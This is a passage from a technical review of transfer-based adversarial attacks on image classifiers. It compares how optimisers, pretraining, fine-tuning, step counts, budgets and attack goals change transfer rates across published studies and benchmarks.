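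The earlier results from Ravikumar's study, including the reversal for ResNet18, come from pairs in which the surrogate and the target share an optimiser, so they can't separate the effect of the surrogate's optimiser from that of the target's. A second set of results crosses the optimisers, which lets us hold the surrogate's fixed and change only the target's. This also removes the problem with the length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations, because both targets are tested on examples from the same kind of surrogate. The table shows transfer rates over examples that fooled the surrogate on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses κ = 30.

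| Network | Surrogate's optimiser | PGD, SGD target | PGD, Adam target | Carlini-Wagner, SGD target | Carlini-Wagner, Adam target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SGD | 88.5% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 79.4% |
| ResNet18 | Adam | 89.4% | 92.9% | 27.8% | 36.2% |
| VGG11 | SGD | 66.4% | 64.7% | 65.2% | 42.7% |
| VGG11 | Adam | 43.7% | 57.7% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | SGD | 71.5% | 65.7% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
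| VGG11 with batch normalisation | Adam | 59.9% | 63.5% | 14.3% | 15.2% |

In all twelve comparisons, the target trained with the surrogate's optimiser is easier to attack, and neither optimiser makes a target safer in general. Some of the gaps are within the spread between random seeds, but the direction is the same under both attacks.

The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. Using the same optimiser for the surrogate and target gave higher transfer in five of six comparisons under Carlini-Wagner but only two of six under PGD. The largest exception is VGG11 with an SGD surrogate, where switching the target from SGD to Adam raised PGD transfer by 19 points and lowered Carlini-Wagner transfer by 9. This is not a clear reversal, because PGD fooled the surrogates on roughly 83% of the usable images in one set of results and 92% in the other, so the surrogates or the settings may not have been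 identical.

Ravikumar and colleagues also say that examples transfer well from SGD-trained to Adam-trained networks but not the other way. This holds for every network under Carlini-Wagner, but under PGD it fails for ResNet18 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, 91.6% of examples transferred from SGD to Adam and 95.3% from Adam to SGD.

#### Why a second study found little effect

Andreina and colleagues tested something else. Their target is an ensemble of three, five or seven networks, each trained on its own share of the data, whose predictions are averaged. The factor is whether the members use a mixture of optimisers or all use the same one. They attacked with Common Weakness and two variants from the same paper, at 8/255, and counted over all images. (They abbreviate Common Weakness to "CW", which elsewhere in this literature usually means Carlini-Wagner.)

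On CIFAR-10, the estimated effect of mixing optimisers in their regression was −0.1 percentage points of accuracy under attack, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 1.0. The three attacks gave similar results, but they are so closely related that this agreement adds little evidence. Mixing also made no significant difference on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, though accuracy under attack was already above 90%.

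Mixing optimisers could have almost no effect even if swapping SGD for Adam has a large one. If the effect depends on whether the target's optimiser matches the surrogate's, some members of a mixed ensemble will match and others won't, so the average may hardly change. Zimmer and Karame later cited this result as showing that the optimiser has minimal impact on robustness, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

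Tuning is another likely reason for the disagreement. Andreina and colleagues tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately for each network. Ravikumar and colleagues started both optimisers at a learning rate of 0.01, which is ordinary for SGD but high for Adam. Andreina and colleagues' tuned rate for Adam on a DenseNet was about 0.0007. The learning rate may therefore explain part of the apparent optimiser effect in Ravikumar's results.

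The attacks could also have contributed to the disagreement, but nobody has run Common Weakness on Ravikumar's networks or PGD on Andreina's. The studies differ in too many other ways for their disagreement to be evidence of attack dependence. Running both attacks on single targets trained with SGD and with Adam, each properly tuned, would show whether the results depend on the attack.

The one large effect in Andreina's regression on CIFAR-10 is for independent tuning of the ensemble members, which is associated with 34.5 more points of accuracy under attack. But each member of the baseline ensembles trained on the whole dataset, while the tuned ensembles split it among their members, so the estimate combines the effects of tuning and splitting. Zimmer and Karame's results suggest that splitting matters a lot. With default settings, their ensembles trained on the full dataset scored 0% under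 Common Weakness at every size. When the data was split evenly at random, ensembles of three, five and seven scored 7%, 45% and 63%.

### Initialisation and shared pretraining

Ravikumar and colleagues trained copies of each network from different seeds and concluded that initialisation hardly affects transfer. The standard deviation of the transfer rate across pairs of copies was below five percentage points under PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, so the finding held for three rather different attacks.

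The surrogate and the target always had different seeds, though, so the experiment shows only that the choice of random starting points makes little difference. It didn't test networks that start from the same weights. Shared starting weights are common in practice, because many developers fine-tune a public network pretrained on ImageNet.

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They used FGSM and PGD attacks at ε = 0.02, about 5 levels out of 255.

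They measured the target's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the attack has completely reversed the ranking, so a lower AUC means better transfer. The table compares pairs in which both networks start from random weights with pairs in which both are pretrained. The surrogate is Inception v3.

| Images | Target | FGSM, both random | FGSM, both pretrained | PGD, both random | PGD, both pretrained |
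|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Inception v3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Retina | DenseNet-121 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Chest | Inception v3 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Chest | DenseNet-121 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Lymph node | Inception v3 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Lymph node | DenseNet-121 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Shared pretraining made transfer easier for retinal and chest images and mostly harder for lymph node images. DenseNet surrogates gave the same pattern. The direction of the effect changed with the type of image but, apart from one tie under PGD, was the same under both attacks in all twelve pairs.

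Bortsova and colleagues link the difference to how much pretraining improves the classifier. Pretraining raised clean AUC by 0.07 to 0.09 on retinal images, by 0.01 to 0.03 on chest X-rays and by at most 0.01 on lymph nodes. Three kinds of image are limited evidence for this link. The lack of improvement on lymph nodes might explain why pretraining didn't help transfer there, but not why it hurt transfer.

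The size of the effect varies with the attack. For Inception v3 on retinal images, shared pretraining lowered the AUC by 0.29 under FGSM and by 0.51 under PGD. Most of the difference arises because PGD did worse than FGSM between randomly initialised networks at this budget. On retinal images, FGSM was the better attack for all four randomly initialised pairs, while PGD was at least as good for all four pretrained pairs. This resembles the finding that BIM does best on networks related to the surrogate, but the pattern doesn't appear on the chest X-rays.

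Pretraining the target is dangerous here mainly because the attacker can download the same weights. When the surrogate was a pretrained Inception model, a pretrained Inception target fell to an AUC of 0.00 on retinal images under both FGSM and PGD, while a randomly initialised target kept an AUC of about 0.5. When the surrogate was randomly initialised, the pretrained target was the safer of the two, with an AUC of 0.69 under FGSM and 0.72 under PGD, compared with 0.29 and 0.51 for the randomly initialised target.

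Bortsova and colleagues also changed the surrogate's training data while keeping the target's fixed. Training the surrogate on a separate set of similar images weakened the attack under both FGSM and PGD in nine of twelve combinations of image type, surrogate and target. In the other three, the AUC stayed the same or fell by at most 0.04. The direction of the effect was again the same under both attacks, but FGSM and PGD are closely related, so this is only a modest check on whether the finding depends on the attack.

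#### Fine-tuning from a public backbone

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 352 classifiers built on 21 public pretrained networks, or backbones, and about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target. Both networks in a pair always share a backbone, so the experiment shows which other differences in training matter once the backbone is shared. It can't show that sharing a backbone raises transfer, because it has no pairs with different backbones for comparison.

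The most important factor was whether the developer fine-tuned the whole network or only new final layers. A mismatch in this choice reduced the attack's success more than a mismatch in dataset did, and the number of new layers mattered least. Targets with a frozen backbone were almost as easy to fool as if the attacker had full access, while fine-tuning every weight gave substantial protection. Arakelyan and colleagues list both FGSM and PGD in their set-up but report these results only for PGD, with four times the usual number of steps, so we can't tell whether the order of importance is the same under FGSM.

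They did try a second loss. Their "backbone attack" runs PGD on the public backbone alone and pushes the features of the altered image away from those of the clean one, using

$$L = 1 - \cos\big(f(x'), f(x)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the backbone's features. This is one case in which BIM and PGD really do differ. At the clean image the two feature vectors are identical, the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so an attack without a random start would never move.

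Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack transferred better than almost all the attacks made on fine-tuned surrogates, and that it worked well however the developer had tuned the target. If so, the protection that comes from fine-tuning every weight is partly specific to attacks on a surrogate's classification loss. They also conclude that the backbone attack beats Square, a strong query attack, but they allowed Square only 10 queries per image, while Zimmer and Karame allowed 500.

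## Step counts, budgets and goals within a single attack

The difficulty of Square as a test depends on its query limit, and gradient attacks have similar settings. Two papers that report BIM results may use different step counts, step sizes, losses, budgets and goals, and any of these differences can change which surrogate looks better.

### Steps and step size

Su and colleagues found that untargeted BIM examples usually transferred better when the attack took fewer steps. They set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so attacks with fewer steps also used larger steps.

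Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, found the same pattern with VGG-16 as the surrogate, 10,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. BIM succeeded on 36.1% of images on average with the usual ten steps and on 51.6% at its best setting. For MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, the figures were 55.6% and 56.7%. MI-FGSM therefore led BIM by 19.5 percentage points at the usual settings but by only 5.1 at their best settings.

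The best step count differed between attacks. MI-FGSM improved as steps were added, then got worse. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, kept improving up to 20 steps, the highest count tested. Any single step count will therefore favour some attacks over others.

Part of BIM's decline may be simple arithmetic. If each of $T$ steps has size ε/T, the attack never needs to clip to the budget, and the final perturbation is

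$$x^{adv} - x = \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)).$$

A pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all $T$ steps move it in the same direction. If seven of ten steps move it up and three move it down, it ends at 0.4ε, whereas FGSM would move it by the full ε. With more steps, the gradient can change sign more often, so the perturbation tends to be smaller, and smaller perturbations usually transfer less well. Momentum makes sign changes rarer, so the perturbation uses more of the budget. Rescaling BIM's perturbations to the average size of FGSM's would show how much of the decline in transfer comes from size alone.

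The same arithmetic may help explain a disagreement about FGSM and BIM. In Wu's experiments, BIM transferred better than FGSM from both ResNet surrogates to every target. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BIM transferred worse than FGSM from ResNet-50 to all seven other ordinarily trained networks, for example 36.5% versus 54.6% on VGG-16. Wu used five steps of 5 levels with a budget of 15, so a pixel could take one wrong step and still finish at the edge of the budget. Wang and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6 levels with a budget of 16, so each wrong step left a pixel 3.2 levels further from the edge. This is only a candidate explanation, because the surrogates and most of the targets also differ. Running both step settings on one set of models would test it with little compute.

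#### Large steps first

Zhang, Yao and Wang also tried schedules in which the steps shrink but still sum to ε. Their exponential schedule uses about 63% of the budget on the first step, and the last five of the ten steps have almost no effect.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, this schedule raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 55.6% to 59.9% but lowered PI-FGSM's from 60.2% to 52.1%. PI-FGSM spreads the part of an update that exceeds the budget over neighbouring pixels. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, its rate rose slightly, from 65.6% to 66.2%. Changing the schedule therefore widened ResNet-18's lead over VGG-16 under PI-FGSM from 5.4 points to 14.1. The averages for the two surrogates may cover slightly different targets, but that can't explain why the lead grew. A study of surrogate architectures could report a modest difference or a large one depending on the schedule, which many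 papers would describe only in an appendix.

For BIM, the schedule mattered much less than the number of steps. The best schedule raised BIM's success rate from 36.1% to 38.4% at ten steps, and from 51.6% to 52.2% when the number of steps could also vary.

### Random starts

A random start can also change how much of the budget an attack uses. Suppose that the gradient always pushes a pixel upwards and that the steps add up to exactly ε. BIM moves the pixel from its original value to the upper edge of the allowed range. PGD may start it anywhere between −ε and +ε, and a pixel that starts at −0.5ε can get only as far as +0.5ε. Averaged over all starting points, the pixel ends at +0.75ε. A comparison of BIM and PGD at these settings would therefore partly measure a difference in perturbation size. Steps that add up to at least 2ε avoid this problem, because the pixel can then reach the upper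 edge from any starting point.

Random points near the image can help transfer when the attack uses several of them. Zhang, Yao and Wang ran MI-FGSM briefly from five random points, averaged the accumulated gradients, and used the average as the initial momentum for an attack that began at the clean image. This raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 55.6% to 64.4%, with about 50% more computation. Initialising the momentum with a short run from the clean image raised it only to 60.7%.

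In another experiment, they computed the gradients on a second copy of the image, which started from random noise, and applied them to the original image. With steps of equal size, BIM's success rate rose from 36.1% to 48.9% with one such copy and to 62.3% with several. Steps that started small and grew gave at best 50.6% with one copy and 62.9% with several. They credit the gain to gradients computed close to the clean image. That fits the evidence from pairs of VGG-19 networks, whose gradients became less similar as BIM moved away from the clean image. However, averaging over several copies also smooths out local bumps in the surrogate's loss, so the gain from one random start in ordinary PGD could be much smaller.

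### Targeted attacks and convergence

Untargeted BIM may transfer better with fewer steps, but targeted attacks can need hundreds. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) argued that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks after a few iterations. According to Gu and colleagues, Zhao's team found that even BIM achieved high targeted transfer when combined with simple transfer methods and given enough steps.

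*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tested the Logit attack, which Zhao's team proposed, with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients. For one pair of networks, the targeted success rate was 31.4% after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For a much harder pair, the rates at the same step counts were 2.3%, 6.6% and 7.5%. All rates are averages of five runs on 1,000 images.

An attack that succeeds on the surrogate may still need more steps to transfer as well as it can. Su and colleagues found that ten steps of BIM already gave very good targeted success on each of their 18 networks when it was attacked directly. Transfer can keep rising long after ten steps. One possible reason is that random resizing gives the surrogate a new version of the image at each step, so a longer attack has to work on more versions.

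Stopping early can leave a ranking unchanged. The six surrogate-target pairs that include the two above ranked in the same order by success rate at 20, 100 and 300 steps, although their rates more than doubled. But three other pairs all had a rate of 0.6% after 20 steps, and after 300 steps their rates were 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.8%. The 20-step attack would not have shown any difference between those three pairs.

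#### The loss function

The Logit attack raises the surrogate's raw score $z_t$ for the desired label $t$. The usual cross-entropy loss also takes account of the other labels. Moving down its gradient means moving in the direction

$$(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i \nabla_x z_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_t},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to label $i$. The Logit attack keeps only $\nabla_x z_t$.

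The factor $1-p_t$ shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the target label. Barring rounding errors, this doesn't affect plain BIM, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. It can matter when momentum accumulates unnormalised gradients, because the early gradients then outweigh the later ones. The sum over other labels changes the direction of the step even in plain BIM. It steers the attack towards suppressing the labels that the surrogate still considers likely, which may differ from those another network considers likely.

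Gu and colleagues report that the logit loss improved targeted transfer by a very large margin. That result concerns the level of transfer, and testing whether the loss also changes the effect of a training factor would require attacking the same surrogates with both losses. There is reason to expect it to change the effect of label smoothing, which directly changes the probabilities in the formula.

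### A reversal from the budget alone

Zhang and colleagues trained some of their CIFAR-10 surrogates with a penalty on input gradients and ran their main comparisons at three budgets. Against DenseNet-121, the penalty lowered transfer at the smallest budget and raised it at the other two. The table shows the change in transfer rate when the regularised surrogate replaced the standard one.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
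|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | 70.7% to 63.7% | 93.0% to 96.9% | 98.6% to 99.9% |
| PGD, targeted | 34.9% to 28.8% | 68.8% to 75.2% | 85.4% to 92.7% |
| AutoAttack, untargeted | 58.6% to 54.4% | 80.5% to 87.4% | 91.0% to 92.0% |

The untargeted PGD reversal is clear, since the error bars are about two points at 4/255 and one at 8/255. Under AutoAttack the error bars are as wide as seven points, so those results add only weak support. Here the finding reversed when the budget changed, but not when the attack changed at the same budget.

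The penalty helped against the other three targets at 4/255 and helped more at 8/255. Against ResNet-50, for instance, the gain grew from 8.0 points to 16.1. Tests on ResNet-50 alone would have shown the effect changing in size but not in sign.

Combining regularisation methods can produce the same kind of reversal. Adding the input-gradient penalty to SAM lowered targeted transfer to ResNet-50 from 35.0% to 28.6% at 4/255, but raised it from 74.7% to 81.8% at 8/255.

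#### Which properties predict transfer

The theory gives a reason to expect such reversals, because smoothness should matter more at larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues tested this by correlating their surrogates' properties with PGD transfer rates. Each cell gives the correlation at a budget of 4/255, then at 16/255.

| Target (CIFAR-10) | Gradient similarity | Smoothness | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
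| ResNet-50 | 0.912 to 0.759 | 0.540 to 0.753 | 0.121 to −0.255 |
| VGG-16 | 0.924 to 0.816 | 0.614 to 0.774 | 0.032 to −0.259 |
| Inception v3 | 0.864 to 0.653 | 0.478 to 0.732 | 0.211 to −0.187 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.875 to 0.585 | 0.418 to 0.701 | 0.286 to −0.107 |

For Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, gradient similarity predicts transferability better than smoothness does at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but smoothness predicts it better at 16/255. Papers that disagree about which property matters more could therefore each be right for the budget they used.

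The correlation with accuracy is weak throughout, but it changes from positive to negative for all four targets, and for all four ImageNette targets as well. These aren't eight independent results, because the targets share the same surrogates. Still, they give good reason to distrust any general claim that more accurate networks make better or worse surrogates.

I suspect the 100% ceiling on transfer rates exaggerates the shift on CIFAR-10. At 16/255 many surrogates are close to it, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between poor surrogates and the rest. DenseNet-121, the easiest target to fool, shows the largest fall in the correlation with similarity. On ImageNette, where standard surrogates are further from the ceiling, the same correlation for DenseNet-121 falls only from 0.859 to 0.853, and similarity remains the better predictor for every target and budget. Repeating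 the CIFAR-10 analysis with log odds instead of success rates would reduce the problem.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

An untargeted attack can succeed even if the surrogate and the target make different mistakes, but a targeted attack needs both to make the same one. The surrogate that works best may therefore depend on the goal.

On CIFAR-10, SAM's lead over Jacobian regularisation was much less consistent in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. In Zhang and colleagues' results for targeted attacks, SAM gave the better surrogate for only 7 of 12 combinations of target and budget. Jacobian regularisation did better against three of the four targets at a budget of 4/255, but SAM did better against all four at 16/255.

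Which of the two penalties on input gradients gives the better surrogate also depends on the attack's goal. Against VGG-16 at 8/255, the penalty on the loss gradient did better for untargeted attacks (93.2% against 91.3% for the Jacobian penalty), but the Jacobian penalty did better for targeted attacks (69.6% against 62.8%). This may be because the loss-gradient penalty acts only on the loss for the correct label, which is the loss an untargeted attack uses, while the Jacobian penalty acts on the scores for all labels, including the one a targeted attacker wants.

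The effect of a larger budget can also depend on the attack's goal. When Su and colleagues used FGSM directly on their networks, raising ε increased untargeted success but reduced targeted success, which stayed below 3%. A single long step away from the correct label can land on almost any other label and still succeed as an untargeted attack, but it is unlikely to land on one chosen label.

Comparisons between untargeted and targeted attacks often change more than the goal. Su and colleagues counted a targeted transfer as successful if the desired label was among the target model's top five predictions, which is more lenient than requiring it to come first. Wang and colleagues gave untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted ones 300. If a surrogate does well with only one type of attack in such a benchmark, the reason could be the goal or the number of steps.

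### Floors, ceilings and crossing curves

A factor that doubles the odds of success raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 98% to 99%, depending on where it starts. The same effect could therefore be missed if the attack is weak or very strong.

Against DenseNet-121, SAM had little room to improve on the standard surrogate when that surrogate already succeeded on nearly every image. In untargeted attacks, SAM's advantage shrank from 17.8 points at 4/255 to 1.4 at 16/255, where the standard surrogate succeeded on 98.6% of images. In targeted attacks at 16/255, the standard surrogate succeeded on 85.4%, and SAM's advantage was 14.1 points. Harmful factors can still be visible when the standard surrogate's success rate is near 100%. Mild label smoothing, for example, lowered untargeted transfer at 16/255 to 75.8%.

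Light adversarial training helped targeted transfer from ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2 on ImageNette more at larger budgets. The success rate rose from 0.6% to 1.1% at 4/255, from 4.2% to 26.2% at 8/255, and from 19.5% to 88.3% at 16/255. The gain at 4/255 looks small partly because when a rate is near zero, even a large increase in the odds adds few percentage points. That explains only part of the pattern, because the factor by which the odds rose also grew with the budget, from about 2 to 8 to 31.

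Plotting transfer against budget, with one line per surrogate, makes these cases easier to tell apart. If two lines start together near zero or meet near 100%, the attack is too weak or too strong at those budgets to compare the surrogates. If they cross in the middle of the scale, as they do for the input-gradient penalty against DenseNet-121, the better surrogate depends on the budget. Plotting log odds also shows whether a gap is closing or only looks smaller because the rates are near 100%.

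The same kind of plot works for the number of steps, provided the step size stays fixed. If the step size shrinks as steps are added, the curve mixes the effects of both.

*LGV* (2022), which introduced the fine-tuned collection of surrogates described earlier, includes such a plot for BIM. Transfer from the single original network peaked at around 50 steps for every target. Transfer from the LGV collection also peaked at around 50 steps against ResNet-family targets, but against Inception v1 and v3 it was already falling by then. The paper uses 50 steps throughout, which favours the original network, so its results understate how well LGV could transfer to the Inception targets with a shorter attack.

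## Benchmarks that run many attacks on the same models

In a benchmark, researchers run dozens of attacks on the same networks, using the same images, perturbation budget and number of steps. The results show how BIM and PGD rank among current attacks, and whether the ranking is the same for every target.

The largest benchmark is TransferAttack, in which Wang and colleagues sort more than 100 attacks into six families. Four of the families are input transformations, new loss functions, ensembles, and gradient-based attacks such as MI-FGSM. The other two are model-related attacks, which alter the surrogate or how gradients pass through it, and generation-based attacks, which train a separate network to produce perturbations.

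The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a budget of 16/255, and untargeted attacks run for ten steps. The default surrogate is ResNet-50. The 13 targets are ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The table gives untargeted success rates over all examples.

| Attack | Published average, 13 targets | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
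| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% |

MEF searches for flat regions of high loss, and OPS computes gradients under many transformations and random perturbations. Both transfer far better than BIM, which has the lowest published average success rate of the 27 gradient-based attacks. That average overstates how well BIM transfers, because it includes the 99.6% success rate on the surrogate. FGSM outperforms BIM on the other ordinary networks and against all five defences.

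Newer attacks are not always better. Wang and colleagues point out that several gradient-based attacks published after VMI-FGSM (52.7%) do worse, including AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%). Common Weakness, the main attack in the experiments on how to train a target, also does poorly. Its published average of 59.7% includes the four models it used as surrogates. On the other nine targets it averages 43.2%, compared with 52.2% for the benchmark's basic ensemble attack. A target that resists Common Weakness might therefore still be vulnerable to a simpler attack.

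### Attack rankings depend on the target

DIM and TIM do best on different targets. DIM randomly resizes the image, while TIM smooths the gradient to approximate attacking many shifted copies of it. The table shows their success rates on VGG-16 and on DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model before it is classified.

| Attack | VGG-16 | DiffPure | VGG-16 minus DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
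| DIM | 71.0% | 19.9% | 51.1 points |
| TIM | 57.9% | 32.3% | 25.6 points |
| DIM minus TIM | +13.1 points | −12.4 points | 25.5 points |

DIM is the better attack on VGG-16 and the worse one on DiffPure, so the ranking of the attacks depends on the target. The gap between VGG-16 and DiffPure also depends on the attack, and is twice as large under DIM. Both comparisons describe the same interaction of 25.5 points, shown in the bottom right corner.

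A reversal in one direction doesn't imply a reversal in the other. VGG-16 is the easier target under both attacks, so a study comparing targets would have found a change in the size of the effect but not in its sign. Comparisons of targets can also change sign. HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it, is easier to fool than the transformer Swin under PI-FGSM (35.3% against 20.6%) but much harder to fool under RAP (26.5% against 53.7%).

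Some apparent reversals arise because the benchmark counts images that the target would misclassify without an attack as successes. Under BIM, the adversarially trained target has an error rate of 39.7%, higher than that of any ordinary target except the surrogate. Under OPS, its error rate is 60.9%, the lowest of all 13 targets. Its error rate is between 39% and 41% under each of FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM, which suggests that it would make most of those errors without an attack.

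#### Four kinds of network

Yu, Gu and colleagues (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, 2023) tested whether attack rankings hold beyond convolutional networks. They ran 12 attacks on seven surrogates and tested the resulting examples on 18 targets, using 5,000 images, 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The targets included convolutional networks, vision transformers, spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which process a shrunken image first and then selected patches if necessary. They counted only examples that fooled the surrogate.

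With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TI (the gradient-smoothing method in TIM) was the worst of nine attacks against VGG-16, at 31.2%, and the best against one of the dynamic networks, at 23.7%. PGD scored 40.9% and 7.7% on the same two targets. The result on the dynamic network is partly due to Yu and colleagues' choice of a setting at which most attacks, but not TI, did worst.

TI's advantage on dynamic networks and TIM's on DiffPure may have the same cause. Smoothing the gradient produces a coarser perturbation, and shrinking or denoising an image should remove less of a coarse pattern than of a fine one. One could test this by shrinking the adversarial images before giving them to VGG-16 and checking whether TI overtakes PGD there too.

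The choice of attack also affected which surrogate was better. Under PGD, examples made on the transformer ViT-B/16 transferred to a spiking version of ResNet-34 more often than those made on ResNet-50 (57.3% vs. 53.8%), but under TI they transferred less often (62.4% vs. 68.7%). Nearly every example fooled its surrogate in all four cases, so the reversal can't be explained by counting only the examples that did.

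#### Targeted attacks

The ranking of attacks also changes with the attacker's goal. In TransferAttack, OPS leads L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, by 91.2% to 76.4% in untargeted attacks, but L2T leads by 56.6% to 37.7% in targeted attacks.

Even that order depends on the target model. Against VGG-16, targeted L2T succeeds on 80.5% of images and targeted OPS on 19.7%. Against the adversarially trained model, L2T succeeds on 0.2% and OPS on 45.2%. Some of the difference between targeted and untargeted results may come from the longer targeted runs.

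### Equal steps, equal copies or equal time

Benchmarks can disagree because they define a fair comparison differently. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 23 attacks against nine defences, using 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. It found that attacks that average the gradient over transformed copies of an image often use different numbers of copies per step. When the researchers gave five such attacks the same number of copies, the oldest, DI, transferred best in every case. TI was often second, ahead of the attacks that scale the image, add noise or mix in other images (Admix).

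The order is different in TransferAttack, where Admix averages 56.6%, VMI-FGSM (the noise method with momentum) 52.7%, DIM 49.6%, the scaling attack 47.9% and TIM 38.8%. The number of copies is a likely reason, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the computation in each. Zhao and colleagues also used a different surrogate, Inception v3, to make these examples.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They compared three attacks that average many gradients per step with simple baselines that used the same image changes and the same number of gradient computations. One of the three attacks was variance tuning, the method behind VMI-FGSM, which computes 20 extra gradients at each step. The baselines transferred better than all three attacks, so the averaging itself probably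 accounts for much of their success.

The ranking of attacks can also change when they are given equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and tested a selection of BIM variants for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, a combination of momentum and random resizing was slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but it ran almost twice as fast and was better after equal time. The combination's success rate rose from below 20% after the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough.

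Running an attack for more steps doesn't always help. One attack's untargeted success against an adversarially trained Inception v3 peaked at around ten steps, although the loss on its surrogates kept rising. Suya and colleagues therefore warn against using success or loss on the surrogate to decide when to stop. They also recommend testing with targeted attacks, small budgets and robust targets, because almost every attack succeeds against ordinary targets at a large enough budget, which hides the differences between attacks.

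None of these rules is generally right for a study of training factors. Equal time suits asking what an attacker can achieve with limited resources, while equal numbers of copies suit testing whether resizing works better than scaling. Either rule could change the ranking of surrogates, so a study should report both the number of steps and the number of gradients per step.

### A stronger attack reorders the surrogates

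Li and colleagues' benchmark, TA-Bench, implements more than 30 attacks and uses 25 ImageNet models. Ten of the models serve as both surrogates and targets, and the other 15 only as targets. The attacks run on 5,000 images for 100 steps of size 1/255, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Results are the target's accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

Li and colleagues first searched for the best combination of image changes and step rules. PGD and BIM were the two weakest options, leaving average accuracies of 91.8% and 91.6%. The best combination, which I will call the combined attack, left 42.4%. At each step, the combined attack adds noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the result, and uses a form of momentum.

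The combined attack uses only one altered image per step, so extra gradient computations don't explain its lead. BIM's weakness doesn't come from having too few steps either, since 100 steps of 1/255 could cover the distance to the edge of the budget more than 12 times.

The next table compares the ten surrogates on the same 15 separate targets. Ranks are in brackets.

| Surrogate | Accuracy under BIM | Accuracy under the combined attack |
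|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.5% (1) | 42.5% (3) |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% (2) | 52.4% (6) |
| VGG-19 | 91.1% (3) | 57.1% (8) |
| BEiT-B | 92.7% (4) | 42.3% (2) |
| ViT-B | 93.2% (5) | 42.1% (1) |
| DeiT-B | 93.7% (6) | 48.9% (5) |
| Inception v3 | 95.2% (7) | 69.7% (10) |
| Swin-B | 95.9% (8=) | 48.7% (4) |
| Mixer-B | 95.9% (8=) | 67.4% (9) |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 96.4% (10) | 55.5% (7) |

The correlation between the models' ranks under BIM and under the combined attack is only about 0.4, where 1 would mean an identical order. VGG-19 beats Swin-B by 4.8 points under BIM but loses to it by 8.4 under the combined attack. A researcher using BIM would recommend older convolutional networks over most transformers, but would recommend the reverse after using the combined attack.

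Checking the BIM result with PGD would not have revealed this. In the experiment where each of the ten models attacked the other nine, BIM and PGD ranked the surrogates in the same order, except that ViT-B and DeiT-B tied under BIM. For each surrogate, the average accuracies under the two attacks differed by at most 0.6 points.

The best attack also depends on the surrogate. The feature-level attacks FIA and NAA suppress features that matter to the surrogate's decision. When Li and colleagues ran both with BIM's steps, FIA did better with ResNet-50 or VGG-19 as the surrogate, and NAA did better with the other eight surrogates.

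### A training factor that changes sign

Most benchmark tables can't show whether a training factor affects transfer. TransferAttack's main comparisons keep the surrogate fixed and use targets that differ in architecture, training and defences at once. If Swin is harder to fool than VGG-16, for example, readers can't tell from the table which of their differences is responsible.

Some attacks in the model-related family change the surrogate's training. DRA, for example, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients lead away from the distribution of natural images. It averages 86.4% in TransferAttack, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM on the ordinary ResNet-50. But the benchmark pairs each such surrogate with only one attack procedure, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would hold with a different one.

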